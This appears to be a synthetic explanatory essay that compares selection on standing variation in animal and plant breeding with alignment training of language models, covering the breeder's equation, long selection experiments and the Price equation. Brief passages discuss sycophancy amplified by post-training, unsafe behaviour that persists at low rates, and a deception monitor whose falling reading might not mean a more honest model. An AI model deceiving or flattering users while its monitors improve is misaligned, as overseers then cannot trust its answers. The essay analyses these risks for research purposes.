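# Selection on standing variation as a model of what alignment training can and cannot change

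## What is selection on standing variation, and why compare it with training a model?

Selection on standing variation is evolutionary change that uses genetic differences already present in a population. When individuals with certain gene variants leave more offspring, those variants become more common. Breeders mostly work this way. Someone who wants cows that give more milk breeds from the best milkers in the herd rather than waiting for a helpful mutation.

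Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, go through a kind of selection too. Developers train a model on an enormous body of text, then train it further to answer helpfully and decline dangerous requests. The further training may give the model new dispositions, meaning tendencies to behave a certain way in certain situations, or it may only change how often the model shows dispositions it already had. If it only changes how often, training cannot make a good behaviour common unless the model already shows it occasionally. A bad behaviour that has become rare might also still be there and could return under other conditions.

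Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, is a concrete example. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares a model before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. For each version, it identifies the ten early and ten late attention heads that matter most to the behaviour. Attention heads are small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Seven of the early ten and nine of the late ten were the same in both versions. The later training left the retrieval of answers almost unchanged and amplified the components that carry the user's stated opinion. This looks like what happens when a breeder selects a variant already present in the herd. However, the evidence covers one behaviour in one pair of models, and nobody was training for safety when the sycophancy increased.

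### Traits, gene variants and the breeder's equation

A trait is anything measurable about an organism, such as height, milk yield or litter size. Genes come in different versions, called alleles, and the traits breeders care about usually depend on a great many genes. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) reports that researchers had found almost 50 places in the genome that affect human height, but that these explained only about 5% of the genetic variation. So breeders have mostly worked with averages and variances rather than individual genes.

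Take the variance of a trait across a herd, V_P. Some of it comes from feed, weather and luck. Some comes from genes, but a breeder cannot use all of the genetic part, because an allele may do its good only alongside a particular partner, and reproduction breaks such pairs up. What passes predictably from parents to offspring is the additive genetic variance, V_A, which comes from alleles whose effects simply add up. Heritability is the ratio of the two:

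h² = V_A / V_P

Hill calls heritability "widely misunderstood". Heritability describes differences within a population, not how much genes matter in building a trait. Cows have four legs because of their genes, but the heritability of leg number in a normal herd is about zero because the cows do not differ in it genetically. A breeder therefore could not use that herd to select for five legs.

The breeder's equation links heritability to the result of selection:

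R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the mean of the chosen parents minus the mean of the whole population. R is the response, the change in the population's mean over one generation. Suppose a trait has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the breeder keeps the top fifth. If the trait follows a bell curve, those animals average about 114, so S is about 14. With a heritability of 0.3, R is 0.3 × 14, or about 4.2, and the next generation averages about 104.2. The other 9.8 points of the parents' advantage came from good conditions or from gene combinations that they could not pass on whole.

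Stronger selection increases the response unless h² is zero, in which case there is no response. In the textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, Bruce Walsh and Michael Lynch give a selection differential of 1.27 standard deviations when a breeder keeps the best quarter and 2.06 when only the best twentieth breed. In the example above, that would raise the response from about 3.8 to about 6.2. Walsh and Lynch find elements of the equation in the statistician Karl Pearson's work of 1903 and credit the animal breeder Jay Lush with popularising it in 1937.

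Strictly, it predicts only one generation because, as Hill points out, selection changes how common each allele is, and so changes the variance that the next round depends on. In practice, the statistical methods built on this theory have worked very well for breeders. They had dominated the genetic evaluation of dairy cattle for over 30 years when Hill wrote, and he describes the genetic gain in American Holstein cows since 1957 as spectacular.

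*Adaptation from standing genetic variation* (Barrett and Schluter, 2008) defines standing variation as the presence of more than one allele at a given place in the genome within a population. De novo variation arises by mutation after selection has begun. A population can adapt faster from standing variation because the allele is already there when selection begins, while a population without it has to wait for a mutation. A standing allele also usually exists in many copies, so it is less likely to be lost by chance. It may also have been through selection before, in another place or an earlier climate.

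Blackgrass, a weed of European grain fields, shows how biologists distinguish standing variation from new mutations. Farmers sprayed it with herbicides, and resistant plants took over. In *Standing genetic variation fuels rapid evolution of herbicide resistance in blackgrass*, Kersten, Chang and colleagues (2023) asked whether resistant plants were already in the fields before spraying. They sampled 47 populations and fully sequenced one gene that the herbicides target. Of the 27 populations with resistance mutations in that gene, 23 had at least two distinct resistant versions of it, and one field had ten that had arisen independently. A high mutation rate could produce the same pattern, so they also simulated the weed's evolution. They concluded that standing variation was the most likely source of the resistance and that new mutations played a minor part.

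Genetic variation can also exist in a population without any visible effect. Barrett and Schluter discuss oldfield mice, which are dark on the Florida mainland and pale on the coastal dunes. Two genes control most of the difference. A mouse with two copies of the dark version of one gene is fully dark whatever version of the other it carries, so a pale variant of the second gene could persist unseen on the mainland until the mice reached the dunes. In 2008 it was still not known whether mainland mice carry that variant. The counterpart in a language model would be a latent capability, something the model can do but rarely or never does under ordinary prompts.

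### How developers make a language model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. An algorithm called gradient descent improves the predictions by adjusting the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, in any of the many voices found in its training text. Given a question, it may answer well, answer rudely, or add three more questions as if the page were an exam. It assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt. These probabilities are its policy, and each reply is a sample from them.

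Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or other models, and train the model to imitate those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers. A typical step samples several answers to each prompt in a batch and gives each answer a numerical reward. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that answers that scored above the average for their prompt become more probable and the others less probable. The reward may come from a program that checks a mathematical result, or from a second model trained to predict human ratings. A third method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and shifts probability towards the better one.

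Developers combine these in different orders. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several openly released models through their stages. OLMo 2 went from base model to supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before preference optimisation, and a separate alignment stage at the end. One line of OLMo 3 applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no supervised examples. This last recipe suits the question about dispositions best, because training can reward only answers that the model came up with by itself.

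Safety training mostly uses the same methods with different examples and rewards. The examples include harmful requests paired with answers that decline and explain why. The rewards favour declining such requests over helping with them, and ideally they also penalise refusing harmless ones.

Training methods may differ in how they act on a model. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) examines two faults, sycophancy and endless repetition, by mapping the internal activity patterns associated with each and tracking them through further training. Supervised fine-tuning substantially altered the inherited patterns, while reinforcement learning changed the behaviour but largely preserved them. If that holds for other behaviours, the comparison with breeding suits reinforcement learning better than supervised fine-tuning. One would also expect this because reinforcement learning works on answers the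 model itself produces.

### What corresponds to what

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) make the comparison most exactly, in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They treat each prompt-answer pair as a member of a population. A trait is any property of a pair that can be scored, such as whether the answer is sycophantic. A training step changes how common each pair is, much as a generation changes how common each kind of animal is. From this they derive the Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology about how average traits change. The table builds on their scheme. Each row is a proposal, and the last column gives what would have to be true for it to hold.

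| In breeding | In training a model | Proposal to be tested |
|---|---|---|
| Population of individuals | The distribution of answers the model gives across prompts | Soubki and colleagues' proposal: changes in the frequency of answers account for changes in behaviour |
| Fitness, or the breeder's choice of parents | Reward | Soubki and colleagues' looser parallel: answers with higher reward gain probability, as favoured parents gain offspring |
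| One generation | One training step | Soubki and colleagues' proposal: the same bookkeeping works from step to step |
| Mutation | Input from outside the model, such as examples written by others | An inference from the definition of de novo variation: without such input, training only reshuffles what is there |

The mutation row is the weakest comparison, because mutations arise without regard to what the organism needs, whereas developers choose their examples for a purpose. Fine-tuning on someone else's good answers is perhaps closer to bringing in a prize bull from another herd. Heritability has no obvious counterpart in training, since an answer does not have two parents.

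Soubki and colleagues also illustrate standing variation with a toy policy that has 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They rewarded quality and tracked a trait that the reward ignored. The trait rose when it was positively correlated with quality and fell when the correlation was negative. If no answer had the trait, it could not change, whatever its link with reward. This last result follows from the set-up, because the mathematics assumes that every answer possible after a training step was possible before it. The result therefore shows how pure selection would behave, but not whether real training is pure selection.

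A real language model gives almost every text some probability above zero, so in that sense the idea of standing variation excludes nothing. But reward can only favour answers that appear during training, so a behaviour must be common enough for training to find. In one experiment on a small language model, Soubki and colleagues ran 100 updates with 16 questions each and eight answers per question, or 12,800 answers in all. A behaviour that appears once in a thousand answers would turn up about 13 times in such a run. One that appears once in a million answers would have a little over a 1% chance of turning up at all.

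### Where the idea comes from

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "superficial alignment hypothesis" for the view that post-training brings out what is already in the model. Under this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A subdistribution is part of a distribution that already exists, so the wording is close to how a breeder would describe selecting from existing variation.

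If the hypothesis is right, a few examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The model still replied safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent, though it did worse when the intent was implicit. Thirteen examples are very few to create a disposition to refuse, so the result fits the idea that they brought out a disposition the model already had. But six out of ten is a poor safety record, and the test was too small for either the 80% or the six out of ten to be reliable.

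*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that the tests in *LIMA* and its successors mainly measured conversational style, which superficial changes can greatly improve, and don't show whether post-training improves reasoning or adds knowledge. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tries to measure how much of what alignment changed is superficial. It isolates the superficial part, adds only that to the base model, and compares the result with the fully aligned model on mathematics, safety, toxicity and truthfulness. The superficial part accounted for much but not all of the gain, and its share was especially large in safety and in reducing toxic language.

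The hypothesis also relied on vague words, especially "knowledge" and "capabilities". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replace them with program length. The complexity of a task T at performance δ, written C(T_δ), is the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance. C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest such program when it can use a model's weights θ. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is small for many practical tasks. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, but any program that works sets an upper limit. They tested three open models on mathematics, translation and following instructions, and found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes could be enough for strong performance on some tasks.

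Their finding about training stages is more interesting for the breeding comparison. A pretrained model could already perform strongly, but getting the most out of it could take a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, a program several orders of magnitude shorter did the same job. One can read this as a rare variant becoming common, but a gigabyte-long program could itself supply much that the base model lacked. All three tasks also test ability. A model may be able both to deceive someone and to refuse to, and the hypothesis does not settle which it will tend to do.

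Writers on AI risk came to the comparison with evolution separately, and they usually compared training with natural selection. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), use the comparison as a warning, because evolution selected humans for reproduction and humans took up contraception. The essay *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine* instead presents evolution as a better description than "learning" of how models acquire language.

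A rival proposal in the debate about AI risk, made in 2026, is that training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. Developers choose the text, the tasks and the reward, as a breeder chooses the conditions and the parents, whereas no one directs natural selection. Dogs are the favourite example, but they make the comparison look stronger than it is, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species. Whether gradient descent is enough like selection for either comparison is a separate dispute. The 2026 proposal is about who controls the selection. The further idea that selection works on variation already present comes from combining the breeding comparison with the superficial alignment hypothesis. This idea makes the comparison easier to test, since breeders have long records of what happens to a trait when they keep selecting and no new variation comes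 in.

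## How far can breeders push a trait before it stops responding?

Breeders can push a trait far beyond the best animal or plant they started with, even if no new gene variants enter the population. The founders carry only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of their variants, and sexual reproduction keeps producing new ones. In one maize experiment, the lines selected for higher values of a trait still have variation to select on after more than 100 generations. Running out of variation is only one reason a trait might stop responding.

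### Old variants in new combinations

Suppose that 100 genes affect a trait. Each gene has two equally common versions, one that adds 1 to the trait and one that adds nothing. For simplicity, each individual carries one copy of each gene, and the environment has no effect. An individual's score then behaves like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. The mean is 100 × ½ = 50. The variance is 100 × ½ × ½ = 25, so the standard deviation is 5. The best of 1,000 individuals will typically be a little over three standard deviations above the mean, at about 66.

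An individual with every helpful version would score 100. The odds against any given founder having them all are about 10³⁰ to 1, so the founding population will not contain such an individual. But about 500 of the 1,000 founders carry each helpful version, so the population has everything needed to produce one.

Recombination, the shuffling of parental genes, brings these versions together. If two parents each score 66, then on average both carry the helpful version of about 44 genes, only one carries it for another 45, and neither has it for the remaining 11 or so. If each offspring takes each gene at random from one parent or the other, the offspring average 66. Their scores vary because the parents differ on 45 genes, with a standard deviation of about 3.3. The best of 100 offspring would score about 74, well above any founder. These two parents could in principle produce an offspring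 that scores 88, and mating with other families can supply the helpful versions that both parents lack.

If the breeder keeps the top fifth in every generation, the parents average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. In this example their offspring inherit the whole advantage, so the first gain is 7 points. Later gains are smaller because the standard deviation shrinks. It equals 10√(p(1 − p)), where p is the frequency of the helpful versions. By the time the mean reaches 90, the standard deviation has fallen from 5 to 3 and the gain is about 4 points. Progress stops near 100 because individuals no longer differ. Real genes that sit close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, which slows the process.

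Hickey and Golding (2021), in *Resampling the pool of genotypic possibilities*, describe recombination as repeated sampling from the possible combinations of a population's variants. Selection keeps the better samples, and the population gradually moves far outside its original range. Similarly, a language model would combine skills it already has into behaviour it has not shown before.

If the breeder can instead only copy whole individuals, as a gardener does with cuttings, copies of the best founder take over the population. The mean reaches 66 and cannot change further without a mutation.

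Without a breeder to pick out the best founder, the population usually gains less than that founder's advantage. Barton and Sachdeva (2024), in *Limits to selection on standing variation in an asexual population*, analysed a population that reproduces by copying, with no mutation or recombination. Fitter individuals leave more copies on average, but the number also depends on chance. Eventually everyone descends from one founder, and the total gain is that founder's advantage. This is rarely the fittest founder, which starts as a single individual and may leave no descendants. A founder with a 5% advantage has only about a 10% chance of establishing a lasting line.

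For a bell curve and fairly strong selection, they found that the winner's expected advantage, in standard deviations, is about

√(2 ln(1.15 N√V₀))

where N is the number of individuals and √V₀ is the standard deviation of fitness on a logarithmic scale. With 1,000 individuals and a standard deviation of 0.01, the winner is about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, or 61 in the 100-gene example. A population of 100,000 raises that only to about 3.8 standard deviations, or 69. More founders are therefore a poor substitute for recombination.

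Experiments on single-celled organisms support the same conclusion. *Chlamydomonas*, a green alga, can reproduce with or without sex. *Adaptation in Outbred Sexual Yeast is Repeatable, Polygenic and Favors Rare Haplotypes* (2022) describes early experiments in which algal populations that went through at most three rounds of recombination had a long-term advantage over populations that only divided.

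### How chance limits a small population

A sexual population can still fall short of the best possible combination of its variants, because useful ones disappear by chance. Each generation inherits a random sample of its parents' genes, so the frequencies of variants fluctuate. These fluctuations, called genetic drift, are larger when there are fewer parents. Geneticists measure the strength of drift with the effective population size, N_e, the size of an idealised population that would lose variation at the same rate. N_e is usually smaller than the actual number of animals.

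In 1960 the geneticist Alan Robertson worked out how much total progress drift allows. In a population whose members carry two copies of each gene, drift removes about 1/(2N_e) of the genetic variance per generation. The response to selection shrinks in proportion. If the first generation's response is R₁, the total is

R₁ × [1 + (1 − 1/(2N_e)) + (1 − 1/(2N_e))² + …] = 2N_e R₁

Some modern cattle breeds have effective population sizes of about 100, according to Hill. Such a breed could eventually gain 200 times its first-generation response from the variation it has now, according to Robertson's formula. About half the gain would come in the first 140 generations.

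The formula assumes a very large number of genes, each under such weak selection that its frequency changes almost entirely by chance. A trait with 100 genes, or strong selection on a few of them, would run out of variants sooner. Barton and Sachdeva also found that copying and sexual reproduction produce the same expected total gain when selection is weak enough, and that recombination increases the gain only when selection is strong relative to drift.

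The formula implies that a breeder who keeps only the very best animals gets a larger selection differential now but a lower limit later, because having fewer parents reduces N_e. Small populations also fix some undesirable alleles by chance, as *Understanding crop genetic diversity under modern plant breeding* points out. An allele is fixed when every individual carries it, and after that selection cannot remove it.

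Even quite small populations can respond to selection for a long time. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment* (2019) reports on mice selected for long shin bones, with only 14 to 16 breeding pairs per generation and an effective population size (N_e) of about 46. Shin length was still increasing steadily at generation 17, and the response was expected to reach its limit around generation 90.

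Mutation also replaces some of the genetic variation that drift removes. Hill gives a typical rate, across many traits and species, of about 0.1% of heritability per generation. Even at this low rate, if new mutations had no harmful side effects, an effective population size (N_e) of 250 would be enough for mutation to balance drift at a heritability of one third. Many do have such effects, so this figure is optimistic.

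### The long experiments

The best-known experiment began in Illinois in 1896. From a single maize population, breeders selected separate lines for high and low kernel oil and for high and low kernel protein. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize* gives the results after 100 generations. Oil started at 4 to 6% and reached 20% in the high line and 1% in the low line. Protein started at 8 to 12% and reached 32% in the high line and 4% in the low line. Both high lines were still responding to selection.

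These results fit the 100-gene example. When geneticists crossed the high- and low-oil lines and bred the descendants for several generations, they found about 50 places in the genome that contributed to the difference. Hill reports that none accounted for more than about 0.3 percentage points of the 17-point difference between the lines, and that their effects mostly added up. With so many small contributions, each generation of selection changes the frequency of any one variant only slightly. Rare helpful variants also add variance as they spread. A gene contributes variance in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the frequency of the helpful version. This is about 0.05 when p is 5% and 0.25 when p reaches 50%. The increase can make up for the variance lost at genes where the helpful version was already common.

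The same thing happened in chickens. In 1957 researchers in Virginia crossed seven partly inbred lines of White Plymouth Rock chickens. They founded two lines from the offspring, and each year they bred from the birds that were heaviest at eight weeks old in one line and lightest in the other. Johansson, Pettersson and colleagues (2010), in *Genome-Wide Effects of Long-Term Divergent Selection*, report a ninefold difference in weight after 40 generations. Sheng, Pettersson and colleagues (2015), in *Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation*, give average weights of 1,412 g and 170 g at generation 40, a little over an eightfold difference, and a 16-fold difference by generation 57.

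The founding population averaged 797 g, with a standard deviation of 120 g. By generation 40, the average bird in each line was therefore about five standard deviations from the founders' mean. If the founders' weights followed a bell curve, fewer than one bird in a million would have been that heavy.

Commercial chicken breeders have also greatly increased body weight without using up its heritable variation. When researchers raised a 1957 strain of meat chicken and a 2001 strain on the same modern feed, the 1957 birds weighed 0.81 kg at eight weeks and the 2001 birds weighed 3.95 kg. Hill reports that the heritability of body weight is still about 25%, its traditional value, even though chickens have lost around half of the alleles present in their wild ancestor.

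### Telling old variants from new mutations

Over 40 or 100 generations, new mutations have time to arise and spread, so geneticists need evidence beyond these weights and percentages to tell where the useful variants came from.

The Virginia experiment provides some evidence about whether variation came from the founders or from new mutations, because it selected for both high and low weight from the same founders. If the founders carried two versions of a gene that affects weight, the high line should tend to fix one and the low line the other. A new mutation could spread in the high line, but selection in the low line would not be expected to remove variation from the same region. Regions where the two lines have fixed opposite versions therefore probably varied in the founders.

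Johansson and colleagues examined more than 57,000 genetic markers and found 998 that had fixed in opposite directions by generation 40. Another 748 had done so by generation 50. Drift can also produce this pattern, especially with an effective population size of about 35, so they simulated the experiment with and without selection. They estimated that selection caused 50 to 70% of the opposite fixations.

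To test whether these regions affect weight, Sheng and colleagues crossed the two lines and bred the descendants to the fifteenth generation, which mixed the high-line and low-line stretches of DNA. They tested 99 regions in 825 birds. Sixteen were associated with weight and together accounted for about 44% of the difference between the lines. No single variant added more than 29 g. About a fifth of the 16 could be false positives at the statistical threshold they used, and at a stricter threshold eight regions accounted for only 20% of the difference. However, a study of 825 birds would miss many small effects. Standing variation probably explains most of the response, but Sheng and colleagues traced less than half of it to specific regions.

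In two of the 16 regions, the low line had fixed the variant that makes birds heavier. Robertson's theory allows for this to happen by chance in a small population. The variants may also have spread because they were close to others on the same chromosome that selection favoured.

At least one important variant in the high line was probably a new mutation. Pettersson, Johansson and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of Adaptive Alleles in Divergently Selected Body Weight Lines of Chickens*, found a long stretch of chromosome 1 that was still variable in the high line at generation 40 but uniform by generation 50. Selection there had evidently started by generation 45, because a subline that split off then already showed part of the change. The most likely explanation was that a strongly beneficial mutation arose between generations 40 and 45 and spread to every bird within five to ten generations.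 An old variant could also have become useful as other genes changed, but the researchers found no sudden change elsewhere in the genome that would explain this.

Another approach is to start with almost no variation. Plant breeders make inbred lines by fertilising plants with their own pollen for many generations, until the plants are nearly identical. In *Standing variation and new mutations both contribute to a fast response*, Durand, Tenaillon and colleagues (2010) took two commercial inbred maize lines and selected the earliest- and latest-flowering plants in each. If the lines had been perfectly uniform, any lasting response would have to come from new mutations. Three of the four selected populations responded within seven generations.

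Part of this response came from variation that inbreeding had not removed. In one of the late-flowering populations, a single variant explained 35% of the differences in flowering time. Of 31 plants tested from the original seed, only one carried it. The best-fitting model also included a steady supply of new heritable changes, adding 1.3 to 2.5% of heritability per generation. That is more than ten times the typical rate, and the researchers treated it as an upper bound because more of the old variation may have remained than they could detect.

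Without records of the founders, geneticists look for traces in the DNA around a selected variant. A new mutation arises on one chromosome and carries the neighbouring DNA with it as it spreads, so the whole population ends up with nearly the same DNA in that region. This is called a hard sweep. Copies of a long-standing variant usually sit beside several different stretches of DNA because of past recombination, and more than one of these stretches can survive when the variant spreads. This is called a soft sweep.

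Neither pattern is conclusive. Several new mutations in the same gene can also produce a soft sweep, which was the problem with herbicide-resistant blackgrass. Elhaik and Graur (2021), in *On the Unfounded Enthusiasm for Soft Selective Sweeps III*, add that an old variant often leaves a pattern that looks like a hard sweep, because only one version of the neighbouring DNA happens to survive.

Elhaik and Graur mainly criticize a 2017 paper by Daniel Schrider and Andrew Kern, who concluded that soft sweeps are the dominant form of adaptation in the human genome. Schrider and Kern trained a program on simulated sweeps, then used it to classify real stretches of human DNA. Elhaik and Graur object that no one has a set of human sweeps whose history is known, so the program could learn only from assumptions. They also say the simulations overestimated past population sizes by a factor of up to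 10,000. Another group had found that the method often mistakes hard sweeps for soft ones when the assumed population history is wrong.

The complaint about population history is the more serious one. Training a classifier on simulations can work if the simulations resemble the real process, but a badly wrong population history would undermine the classification. The method then could not establish how common soft sweeps are in humans, though this would not mean they are rare. The dispute matters less for breeding experiments, because researchers know the number of parents, the number of generations and the direction of selection.

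Controlled experiments can avoid much of the problem. *How does adaptation sweep through the genome* (2012) proposes using large populations of yeast or worms that start with known variation and reproduce sexually, so that both kinds of sweep could appear. Researchers have since run many such experiments with yeast. *Embracing Complexity* (2023) reports that standing variants respond first in these experiments and that new mutations are not the main source of adaptation. The experiments mostly concern early adaptation, so they do not rule out a larger role for mutation after the standing variation is used up.

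### Why a trait stops responding

A selection plateau has several possible causes. The simplest is that the useful variation has run out, as it does at 100 in the 100-gene example. This is also the obvious cause to suspect when a model's training stalls. In one experiment, two lines of mice selected for building large nests had both stopped responding. When researchers crossed the lines and resumed selection, the nests became larger again, as we would expect if each line had lost useful variants that the other still carried.

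A trait can also reach a physical floor, such as zero oil in maize kernels. Labroo, Studer and Rutkoski (2021), in *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding*, say the low Illinois lines stopped responding because of physiology and the difficulty of measurement. Near zero, plants may still differ genetically in how strongly they suppress oil, but if their kernels all measure about the same, a breeder cannot tell which to choose.

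Natural selection may also oppose the breeder, as it did in the inbred maize experiment. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* (Durand, Tenaillon and colleagues, 2015) covers 16 generations of the plants. The early-flowering families kept responding, but most of the late-flowering ones stopped after about seven generations, even though they still varied genetically. The latest-flowering plants were poorly fertile in the local climate, so they left no offspring for the breeders to select. One family kept flowering later until, by generation 14, it flowered too late in the season to produce viable seed and died out.

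The low-weight Virginia chickens stopped responding to selection after about 25 to 30 generations. Some of these birds eat so little that they never reach sexual maturity, so the smallest cannot always breed. The high-weight line has a related problem, but the researchers have kept it going by restricting the birds' feed from the age of selection.

A population may also have much genetic variation that selection cannot use. Suppose a gene has versions A and B, and each animal carries two copies. AB animals score 1, while AA and BB animals score 0. If both versions are equally common, half the animals are AB and the mean is ½. A breeder who keeps only AB animals has a selection differential of ½. But a quarter of their offspring are AA, half are AB and a quarter are BB, so the mean is ½ again. The response is zero because the additive variance is zero, even though all the variation in the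 herd is genetic.

Reversing the direction of selection helps to separate these causes, and so does ceasing to select.

| Why the trait stopped | If the breeder reverses selection | If the breeder stops selecting |
|---|---|---|
| Useful variants have run out | Almost no response until new mutations arise | The trait stays about where it is |
| The trait has reached a physical floor | It rises, if genetic differences remain | It stays near the floor |
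| Natural selection opposes the breeder | It responds quickly | It tends to move back |
| The best animals depend on gene pairs that reproduction splits up | Little or no response at first | It stays about where it is |

Labroo and colleagues report that the Illinois breeders reversed selection in some of their maize at generation 48 and that the plants responded rapidly. Hill (2012), in *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, takes this as evidence that abundant genetic variation remained at around generation 50. Half a century of selection for low oil had therefore not removed the variants that raise oil content. The experiment continued long after this test, however, and the low-oil line may have lost more of its variation since.

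If a line responds quickly to reversed selection, it has not run out of genetic variation, but it could have stopped shrinking because of either a physical lower limit or opposing natural selection. The Virginia sublines are more informative about which one applies. The researchers periodically split off groups of birds and stopped selecting them for weight. After some generations, the groups from the low line were heavier than the birds still under selection. Pettersson and colleagues compared the DNA of one such group with that of the selected low line and found small differences spread across the genome. They interpreted this as natural selection removing variants that had kept the birds small while harming their health or fertility, though the evidence for any individual variant was weak.

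## Can safety training be written in the equations of selection?

Safety training can largely be written in the equations of selection. The Price equation, which biologists use to separate selection from other causes of evolutionary change, holds exactly for a single update of a language model. For a common form of reinforcement learning, another formula gives each answer's new probability from its old probability and its reward. Under this formula, training makes unsafe answers rarer but never impossible, and where they were very common they can remain fairly common. But the Price equation cannot show whether training creates anything new, because it would hold in either case.

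### The Price equation for one training update

Suppose a model can respond to a dangerous request in three ways, and one update changes their probabilities as follows.

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | After divided by before (ω) | Trait score (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50% | 65% | 1.3 | 0 |
| Harmless general advice | 30% | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| Dangerous instructions | 20% | 5% | 0.25 | 1 |

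The trait here is being unsafe, so dangerous instructions score 1 and the other answers score 0. Soubki and colleagues call the average score the trait level, T, which falls from 0.2 to 0.05, a change of −0.15. The ratio ω corresponds to fitness, and it is 0.25 for dangerous instructions because they are a quarter as common as before.

The average of ω, weighted by each answer's old probability, is always 1, because old probability times ω gives new probability, and the new probabilities add up to 1. This holds as long as no answer rises from a probability of exactly zero, since calculating its ω would require dividing by zero.

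The Price equation follows in a few lines. Let E stand for an average under the old probabilities, s′ for an answer's score after the update, and Δs for s′ − s, any change in the score itself. The new trait level is the average of s′ under the new probabilities, which equals E[ωs′]. So the change in the trait level is

ΔT = E[ωs′] − E[s]

Replacing s′ with s + Δs gives

ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] + E[ωΔs]

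The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Since ω averages 1, the first two terms are the covariance of ω and s:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

In the example, the scores stay the same, so the last term is zero. The average of ωs is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and subtracting the old trait level of 0.2 gives −0.15.

The covariance is the selection term, and E[ωΔs] is the transmission term. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives the same equation for organisms. A parent's fitness is its share of the next generation divided by its share of the present one, and transmission covers any systematic difference between parents and their offspring. In the earlier example of the breeder's equation, selection contributed 14 points and transmission −9.8, because the offspring kept only part of their parents' advantage. Frank (2012) emphasises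 in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that the transmission term includes every influence other than selection, such as a new food source or a lightning strike.

### Traits in the answer and traits inside the model

A set of dangerous instructions is equally dangerous whichever version of the model wrote it. So for any trait that a grader scores from the answer alone, Δs is zero and selection accounts for the whole change, as long as the grader stays the same. If developers switched to a stricter grader halfway through, the scores would change even if the model did not.

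Researchers also measure traits inside a model. As a model processes text, it computes numbers called activations, and some patterns in them track concepts such as deception. Training changes the weights that produce these numbers, so the same prompt and answer can give a different reading afterwards, and Δs need not be zero. When Soubki and colleagues ran the same answers through a model at different points in training, the average size of the transmission term was 55.2% of the average observed change for internal features initially associated with correct answers, but 2.1% for those associated with wrong ones.

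The distinction between selection and transmission affects how to interpret safety monitoring. Suppose a team tracks an internal sign of deception and the reading falls during training. The model may be writing fewer deceptive answers, which would be selection. Or it may be writing just as many, but with each one producing a weaker reading, which would be transmission and would leave the model no more honest. Running a fixed set of old answers through the new model would help distinguish the two.

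### How reward changes the probability of an answer

The Price equation takes the new probabilities as given. To predict them, one needs a rule that connects them to reward, and reinforcement learning has one, at least in an idealised form. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, partly to preserve the abilities it already has. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new ‖ old)

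KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is the average of log(new/old) over the new model's answers, and it is zero if the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

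Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Call the policy in the formula p, and let q be any other policy. From the formula, log(q/p) equals log(q/old) − reward/β + log Z. Averaging this over q's answers, multiplying by β and rearranging gives

average reward − β × KL(q ‖ old) = β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ p)

The left side is the quantity that training is meant to maximise. On the right, log Z does not depend on q, and KL(q ‖ p) reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p, so p is the best policy.

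*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a belief update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same optimum whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check. The formula therefore applies both to rewards for declining dangerous requests and to rewards for correct arithmetic.

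It also shows what a small step does to a trait. In the notation of the Price equation, ω = exp(r/β)/Z, where r is the reward. If the differences in reward are small compared with β, then exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and

ω ≈ 1 + (r − r̄)/β

where r̄ is the average reward. Adding a constant does not affect a covariance, so putting this into the selection term gives

ΔT ≈ Cov(r, s)/β

A small step therefore changes a trait in proportion to its covariance with reward, even if nobody rewards the trait itself.

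If the trait is the reward itself, the covariance becomes a variance, and average reward rises by about Var(r)/β. The statistician Ronald Fisher published a similar result for natural selection in 1930. Fisher's result, as restated in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026), is that the part of the change in mean fitness caused directly by selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness.

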